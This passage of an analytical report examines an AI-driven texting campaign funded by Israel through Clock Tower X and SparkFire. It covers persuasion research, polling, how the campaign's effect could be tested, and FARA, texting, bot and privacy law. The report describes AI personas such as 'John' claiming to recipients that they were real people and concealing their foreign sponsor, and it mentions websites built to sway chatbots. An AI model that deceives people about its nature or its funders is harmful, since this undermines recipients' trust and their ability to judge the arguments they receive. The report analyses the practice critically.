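John might therefore have done better with Beth Surdut by admitting that he was an AI than by insisting that he was real, though she disliked the idea of talking to one. The experiments don't cover her situation, because a researcher told participants whom they were supposedly talking to, and nobody was caught lying. A recipient who catches John in a lie has a reason to distrust his arguments, and may distrust Israel more after finding out who paid for the messages.

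*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) argues that research has neglected this sort of cost. Most studies measure how opinions change when people have to read the messages, not whether they consider the approach legitimate. Stefanie Party, a woman in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day, gave Javaid an example. Even if an AI seemed to be giving her good information, she said, "I really have no idea who's on the other side of that."

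Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The texts mixed the two. Recipients could weigh John's claims about the benefits of the alliance, but those who didn't know the Israeli government was paying for the claims couldn't take that into account.

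The low reply rates are a reason to doubt that the texts persuaded many people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues more generally that AI's strong results in persuasion experiments don't carry over to the real world, because there is a lack of evidence that AI is persuading people there. That conclusion goes a little too far for a campaign like this one. The lack of evidence is a weaker reason for doubt than the reply rates, because SparkFire and its client hold the records that could show an effect and have published none of them.

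### What the polls can and can't show

American opinion of Israel worsened while the texts were going out. Axios reported that 60 percent of Americans viewed Israel unfavourably in a spring 2026 Pew Research Center survey, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Critics of the campaign can easily read this as proof that it failed.

The texts could not have caused or prevented such a large change. Seven percent of American adults is about 19 million people, many times the number that SparkFire is likely to have contacted. If the texts persuaded 2,100 people, the top of the range estimated above, the national figure would move by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, which is too small for any poll to detect.

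The wars reached far more people than the texts did. The Quincy Institute says that American views of Israel fell further as it attacked Lebanon and Iran, and the strikes on Iran began only weeks before Pew published its results. The texts had been going out for about four months by then, so most of the year between the two surveys had passed before anyone received one. Even if the war lowered recipients' opinion of Israel, the texts could have made the drop smaller, or larger if enough people resented them.

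Support for Israel among young conservatives, whom Parscale wanted to keep on Israel's side, also began to fall before his contract. In a March 2025 Pew poll that the Quincy Institute cites, fewer than half of Republicans under 50 viewed Israel favourably, down 15 points in three years. By 2026, Gallup found that more Americans sympathised with the Palestinians than with the Israelis, and the gap was 30 points among those aged 18 to 34.

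Comparing answers to different poll questions can make the trend look worse than it is. In July 2026 Pew found that 69 percent of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of the Israeli government and 42 percent had one of the Israeli people, The Jerusalem Post reports. Neither figure can be compared directly with the 60 percent who had an unfavourable opinion of Israel as a country in the spring.

Israel's Foreign Ministry has commissioned its own polls. One, by the marketing group Stagwell in July 2025, found that 66 percent of Americans believed Israel had killed mostly civilians in Gaza. A poll like that could help Parscale's team decide which concerns to answer, but it couldn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

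### The verdict in Jerusalem

Some Israeli officials seem to have judged Parscale by the same trend. The complaint in July 2026 that things had "only gotten worse", which Ynet relayed from Time magazine, may fairly describe Israel's standing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of his work, let alone of the texts. Parscale was also responsible for videos, websites and advertising, and the complaint came during a public quarrel over whether his campaign had undermined Trump's deal with Iran.

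Israel's spending, however, suggests that someone thought the work was worth continuing. In June, a month before the complaint appeared, Havas agreed on Israel's behalf to pay Clock Tower X $4.5 million a month. But a government at war might also keep paying because it had no better plan.

In October 2024 Avi Cohen-Scali, director-general of Israel's Diaspora Affairs Ministry, said an earlier advocacy programme, Voices of Israel, had "failed by every conceivable parameter". Yaakov Katz, a senior fellow at the Jewish People Policy Institute, told the Quincy Institute that good public relations cannot make up for bad policies. If Katz is right, support for Israel could have fallen even if Parscale persuaded some people.

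The institute concludes that Israel's new tactics have "so far proved insufficient" to counter the loss of support, but it warns against underestimating them. Its conclusion is a reasonable reading of the polls and does not rule out a small effect.

Parscale's team has claimed success for another part of the campaign, the websites meant to influence AI chatbots, but it declined to give Axios any data and has published none. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas using wording from one of the sites, the answer cited none of the campaign's sites, though one search proves little.

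### A test that would settle it

Researchers could fairly test whether the messages changed minds by texting only half of a list and surveying both halves, but the effect would be too small to detect. If the texts changed the minds of four people in 1,000, researchers would need about 235,000 completed interviews in each half to have a good chance of detecting it.

A better test would focus on people who reply. SparkFire would send everyone on a list the same greeting. When someone answered, a computer would randomly assign them to one of two conversations. In the first, John would argue for Israel and send links, as he did with Jessica. In the second, he would ask about Israel and listen, without arguing or sending links.

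Some weeks later, an independent polling company would ask both groups the same questions about Israel, without mentioning Friends for Peace. It would have to include people who had stopped replying after one text. Leaving them out would repeat the mistake behind a 45 percent conversion rate, since the people who keep replying to John are likely to be the ones who find his arguments agreeable.

If 10 to 20 percent of those who reply go on to a long conversation, and those conversations have a 21-point effect, the difference between the two groups would be 2 to 4 points. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 4,200 interviews in each group. If one in ten people agreed to be interviewed, SparkFire would need 84,000 replies, which at Vector's rates would mean texting between 840,000 and 1.7 million people. That may be more than the campaign reached, but it is realistic for a company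 that says it can reach millions. Asking people for their opinions before John starts arguing would reduce the number of people needed, because the researchers could then measure how much each person's opinion had changed.

A third group could learn at the start that John was an AI and that Israel was paying for the messages. Comparing this group with the first would show whether hiding those facts won over more people than it lost. The pollsters should also ask how much people trust Israel, because some might accept one of John's arguments but think less of the country for how it approached them. A second survey at least six months later would show whether any change had lasted.

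Israel may get somewhat better evidence from Starboard's pilot project, which includes a baseline measurement. But before-and-after measurements can't separate the effect of Starboard's work from the effects of other events during the project. Unless the company also leaves out a randomly chosen part of its audience for comparison, its cost per convert will be as hard to interpret as SparkFire's 45 percent.

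## Did the senders have to say who was paying?

The senders probably did have to say who was paying. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires a firm that distributes material for a foreign government to say so in the material, and John's greeting to Jessica named neither Clock Tower X nor Israel. Laws on mass texting, bots, personal data and elections are also relevant to the campaign, but on the published facts, none of them clearly required the senders to name their sponsor.

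### The label FARA requires

Section 4 of the Act (22 U.S.C. 614) requires a registrant's informational materials to include "a conspicuous statement" that the registrant is distributing them for its foreign principal and that the Justice Department has more information. The registrant must also file copies with the department within 48 hours of starting to send them out. Section 4 also covers a registrant that causes someone else to send the materials, so Clock Tower X could not avoid it by paying SparkFire to send the texts.

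Clock Tower X labels much of its other work. The April email about Iran that it filed came from an Allyvia address and has the full notice. Clock Tower X (2026) also filed a June email that has the full notice and asks readers to forward it to three friends. The same filing shows the notice on the Allies for Peace YouTube channel.

The firm files even one-line social media posts. A submission by Clock Tower X (2026) on 9 August lists posts from the previous few days, including "Does the U.S.-Israel alliance make America safer?" The senders asked similar questions by text. The notice is on the list's cover page. The wording of the posts doesn't include it, though their images or the accounts' profiles may.

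John's greeting, which Cleveland-Stout quotes in full, includes an opt-out instruction but no notice. The notice on the websites is about 165 characters long, and the greeting is about 140. Adding the notice would only have roughly doubled the length of one text, so lack of space is a poor excuse for omitting it.

A FARA lawyer who spoke to Cleveland-Stout anonymously said the statement belonged in the texts. Clock Tower X has not explained publicly why it wasn't there. The firm could argue that the greeting was only a question, and that the real material was the video or website behind the link, which does have a label. That argument might work for people who never replied, because "Got a moment to chat?" hardly expresses a position, and Congress didn't define "informational materials" when it substituted that term for "political propaganda" in the Act in 1995.

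A label behind the link is not enough in Jessica's case, because John argued with her in the texts themselves, warning her about fake Gaza accounts and praising the alliance. Someone who read those texts but never opened the link would not have seen any label.

A more technical defence is that each AI reply had an audience of one. Apart from printed matter, the rule applies to material meant for two or more people, and an AI reply written for Jessica went only to her. It is unclear how courts would apply a law from 1938 to AI conversations. But several recipients got the same video and website, so a judge would probably look at the campaign as a whole. Otherwise a foreign government could avoid the labelling rule by having a chatbot reword its message for each reader.

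The sender who acknowledged being "supported by Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel" came closest to complying. That statement names the firm and the government but doesn't refer the reader to the Justice Department, and it reads like an answer to a question rather than an opening message. Including a notice in the first text would have been the safe choice, since the sender could not know which recipients would continue the conversation long enough to ask.

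### Text scripts and SparkFire's registration

Clock Tower X submitted 38 batches of informational materials between 29 May and 2 August 2026, ten of them on 2 June. The U.S. Department of Justice lists only the date and type of each batch, and no published account identifies a text script among them.

Clock Tower X could easily have filed John's greeting and any prepared replies as templates. It did this with its June and July emails, filing templates with a placeholder for the recipient's first name rather than every copy. Replies that a language model composed during a conversation would have been harder to file. Filing the model's instructions would show the department what the firm wanted said but not what recipients read. Filing whole conversations would put remarks like Chantel's about her father into a public database, unless someone removed the personal details first.

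Clock Tower X may also have been filing late. It submitted the email of 22 April on 29 May, more than five weeks later. Unless the firm had already filed another copy, it missed the 48-hour deadline. Late filing could explain a missing script from the spring, but the texts had been going out since November.

No report mentions a FARA registration by SparkFire. The department's list includes only Clock Tower X's filings, so it doesn't show whether SparkFire registered. A subcontractor can be a foreign agent, because the Act covers people who do publicity work at the direction of someone largely financed by a foreign government. Other firms working through intermediaries have registered. Shaw reports that Starboard, the Virginia marketing company that a Tel Aviv firm hired on Israel's behalf, did so in October 2026, days before the midterm elections.

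SparkFire was one step further from the Israeli government than Starboard, since its money came from a firm that had already registered. People who do clerical work for a registrant don't have to register, and SparkFire might argue that its work was similar because it only supplied software and delivered messages.

That argument is hard to reconcile with SparkFire's statement, as reported by Ynetnews, that its staff "interact directly with recipients". Employees who discussed Israel with Americans on Israel's behalf were doing more than clerical work and would normally have to file the short individual form that Convergence's staff filed. Eight people filed such forms for Clock Tower X between 18 May and 31 July. The list doesn't include their employers, so some could work for SparkFire.

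### Mass-texting law

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) requires anyone, including political senders, to get consent before using an autodialer to call or text a mobile phone. Inside Political Law's *Political Campaigns Among Entities Alleged to Have Violated TCPA* (2020) describes a lawsuit against Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign over automated texts that linked to a YouTube advertisement, much as John's texts linked to a video. The plaintiffs cited guidance from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and sought up to $1,500 per message. The same month, a federal court in Minnesota refused to dismiss a case over unsolicited messages from Donald Trump's re-election campaign, which Parscale was then managing.

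A year later, *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) made such suits much harder to win. The Supreme Court held that equipment counts as an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator, which software that texts a purchased list generally doesn't do. If SparkFire used a purchased list, which seems the most likely source of the numbers, it probably didn't need consent.

The 2021 *Duguid* ruling weakens Bedor's theory that SparkFire employed people to press send for legal reasons. Human senders were useful protection before the ruling, and a cautious company might still want them, but the source of the phone numbers now matters more than who pressed the button. If SparkFire had generated numbers at random, it would have risked damages under the TCPA of $500 for each unlawful text, or $1.5 billion for three million texts.

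Plaintiffs have kept trying, and *Political Advocacy Group American Edge Hit with Class Action* describes a 2023 case against a group that lobbies for the technology industry. That group resembles Friends for Peace more than Sanders or Trump does, because it was promoting a cause and not a candidate. *Republican National Committee Hit with Class Action Over Alleged Spam Texts* covers another case from that year, in which the plaintiff relied on the TCPA's separate ban on an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Two months after he sued, the federal appeals court for the western states held in a different case that a text message is not a voice. The FCC ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial, but that ruling covers calls, not AI-written texts.

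The national do-not-call registry doesn't help recipients either, because it restricts sales calls and the texts weren't selling anything. Its protection of mobile phones is also in doubt. Duane Morris' *Florida Federal Court Holds That The TCPA's Do-Not-Call Provisions Do Not Apply* describes a lawsuit by a man who received five unsolicited texts although his number was on the registry. The judge ruled that the FCC had exceeded its authority by extending the registry's protection to mobile users.

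Phone carriers' registration rules for bulk texts are stricter, at least as written. If Friends for Peace doesn't legally exist, its registration should list someone else's name, along with sample messages. But these rules are terms of business, so a recipient has no right to sue a sender who breaks them, though a carrier can block the sender.

Clock Tower X's websites had "Mobile T&C" links before the first news report about the texts. On 4 February, five days before that report, the firm submitted a filing that contains Allyvia's *A Strategic Power Move* (2026) and a page from a sister site, Culturavia, that has one of these links. Terms of this kind usually cover people who have signed up, and none of the known recipients describes signing up.

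### Bots and personal data

California has the best-known law on undisclosed bots, and Bedor and some of Cleveland-Stout's recipients live there. Since 2019 the state has prohibited using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to sell something or influence a vote in an election. None of the known texts about Israel openly did either. The law also defines "online" in terms of websites and applications, which may exclude text messages. It defines a bot as an account with essentially no person behind it, and SparkFire says there were people behind its texts. Maine and Utah have newer disclosure laws, but these cover dealings with consumers.

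Even if a bot law had applied, it would only have required the senders to disclose that "Emma" was a machine, and they could still have left out any mention of Israel.

State laws on telephone solicitation have a similar limit. 404 Media's *RNC Sued Over WinRed's Constant 'ALL HELL JUST BROKE LOOSE!' Fundraising Texts* reports that a Utah family is suing the Republican National Committee under one of these laws over fundraising texts that, the family says, kept arriving after it tried to unsubscribe. The senders of the texts about Israel asked for opinions rather than donations.

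Those opinions are personal data. The Intercept reports that SparkFire stores them, and Parscale has said that responses went to the Israeli government. The United States has no general federal privacy law that would forbid this. Federal restrictions on sending Americans' personal data abroad apply to named adversaries such as China and Iran, not to Israel.

Some states go further. California gives residents the right to learn what a company has collected about them and to have it deleted. This applies only to larger companies, such as those that buy, sell or share data on at least 100,000 Californians. About 12 percent of Americans live in California, so a mailing to 500,000 people across the country would reach about 60,000 Californians. SparkFire might fall below the threshold on its Israeli work alone but pass it once its other customers' lists are added. Texas requires consent to process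 data that reveals a person's religion, which people may well mention when discussing Israel, but it largely exempts small businesses.

People who visited Allyvia had more control over their data than people who answered John. By August 2026 the website had a link marked "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information", the wording California prescribes. The published texts offer only a way to stop further messages. They don't mention that SparkFire might keep recipients' answers or that Israel might receive a report on them.

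### Messages about Israel and messages about candidates

In June 2026, Kai Newkirk, a Democrat challenging Representative Greg Stanton in an Arizona primary, complained to the state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, that the texts were election interference. According to Raw Story's *Dem congressional candidate files bombshell election interference complaint with state AG* (2026), Newkirk said Israel was funding AI persuasion texts that were "hitting voters in our district". He argued that US policy on Gaza was a major issue in the race and that the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC was Stanton's top contributor.

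Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money to influence American elections at any level. But in *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (2011), a federal court read the ban as allowing foreigners to engage in issue advocacy, meaning speech that doesn't expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat. The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment without an opinion. A text that asks what someone thinks of Israel and then defends Israel is issue advocacy, even if sent shortly before a primary in which Israel is a major issue.

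None of the text messages Raw Story quotes mentions Newkirk, Stanton or the primary. If one had urged people to vote for the candidate who stood by Israel, his complaint would be much stronger. He also took it to Mayes, a state official. The Federal Election Commission and the Justice Department enforce the federal ban, so Mayes would have needed a state law to act on.

The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Issues Bipartisan Warning to Suspected Election Scam AI Robocallers* records that Mayes previously joined other attorneys general in warning a company over robocalls in the New Hampshire primary. Those calls allegedly used AI to impersonate the president and discourage people from voting, which is very different from John asking for views on Israel. There has been no public sign of what her office did with Newkirk's complaint.

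SparkFire's texts in the Texas Senate race in August were election messages, and the committee that paid for them had to report the spending. There could be a problem if SparkFire chose the recipients using stored data gathered at Israel's expense, because the committee might then have received something of value that a foreign government had paid for. Nothing published suggests that this happened, but nobody outside the company can check.

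People can also work for both Israel and a candidate. EconoTimes' *DOJ Lists Foreign-Agent Forms for Workers Drop Site Links to Rogers* (2026) relays a Drop Site News report that connects Abigail Ronson and Jesse Stokes to Mike Rogers's Republican Senate campaign in Michigan. Both had filed foreign-agent forms for the Israeli project. This overlap is legal if no foreign money or direction enters the campaign. Most political donations by American firms with foreign clients are also legal. The Quincy Institute counts $1.8 million in such donations since 2023 by firms that work for Israel, and says this doesn't mean anyone broke the law.

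### Enforcement

Recipients can't sue under FARA, so enforcing the labelling rule is up to the Justice Department. The lawyer who spoke to Cleveland-Stout expected the department, if it acted at all, to send a letter of inquiry asking Clock Tower X to comply. A wilful failure to label carries at most six months in prison and a $5,000 fine, compared with up to five years in prison for a wilful failure to register.

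Prosecution became less likely in February 2025, when the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, limited criminal FARA charges to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". In the same passage, which FARA.us' *AG Bondi Issues Important FARA Directive* reproduces, she told the department's FARA staff to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance. Bondi also disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force, which Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) describes as the source of a number of criminal investigations under Trump and Biden.

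The law firm King & Spalding's article *Trump's DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) suggests that the new policy may exclude operations that put information into the United States, as opposed to those that take it out. John's messages to Jessica put information in. The campaign also sent Americans' responses about the Iran talks back to Israel, but that is hardly espionage.

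FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update*, however, predicted new enforcement after a later presidential memorandum that refers to foreign "influence networks". A jury has since convicted David Rivera, a former Florida congressman, of FARA violations, according to FARA.us. The Justice Department had charged Rivera in 2022 over work for Venezuela, so the verdict is weak evidence of whether the department wants to bring new cases.

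The department has also proposed a regulation that would add requirements for labelling informational materials, according to Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement*. New wording on electronic messages could remove some of the doubt about conversations, though existing law is clear enough about a text that argues Israel's case.

No lawsuit, bill or official inquiry aimed at the texts has become public since the Journal's report in July 2026, though the department could have sent Clock Tower X a letter without announcing it. The only known formal complaint is Newkirk's, which came a month before the Journal's story. In November 2025, the Quincy Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen wrote to the department about a different contractor, Bridges Partners, and the influencers it paid on Israel's behalf.

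Members of Congress often ask for FARA investigations. ICNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits* lists dozens of requests since 2018, including one about National Students for Justice in Palestine and several about the anti-war group Code Pink. None is about Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X. The list mainly covers nonprofits, though it includes some companies and individuals, so it could have missed a letter about the firm.

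The best-known critics of Parscale's work complained about things other than the texts. Ynetnews reports that Vice President Vance accused Israel of working against American peace talks with Iran. He objected to the content, and labeling every message would not have addressed that objection. No report connects his remarks to any action by the Justice Department.

Steve Bannon complained about Parscale's job at Salem Media, but FARA doesn't bar a registered agent from holding a senior position at a broadcaster. It requires the agent to disclose the foreign work, which Parscale had done when he registered.
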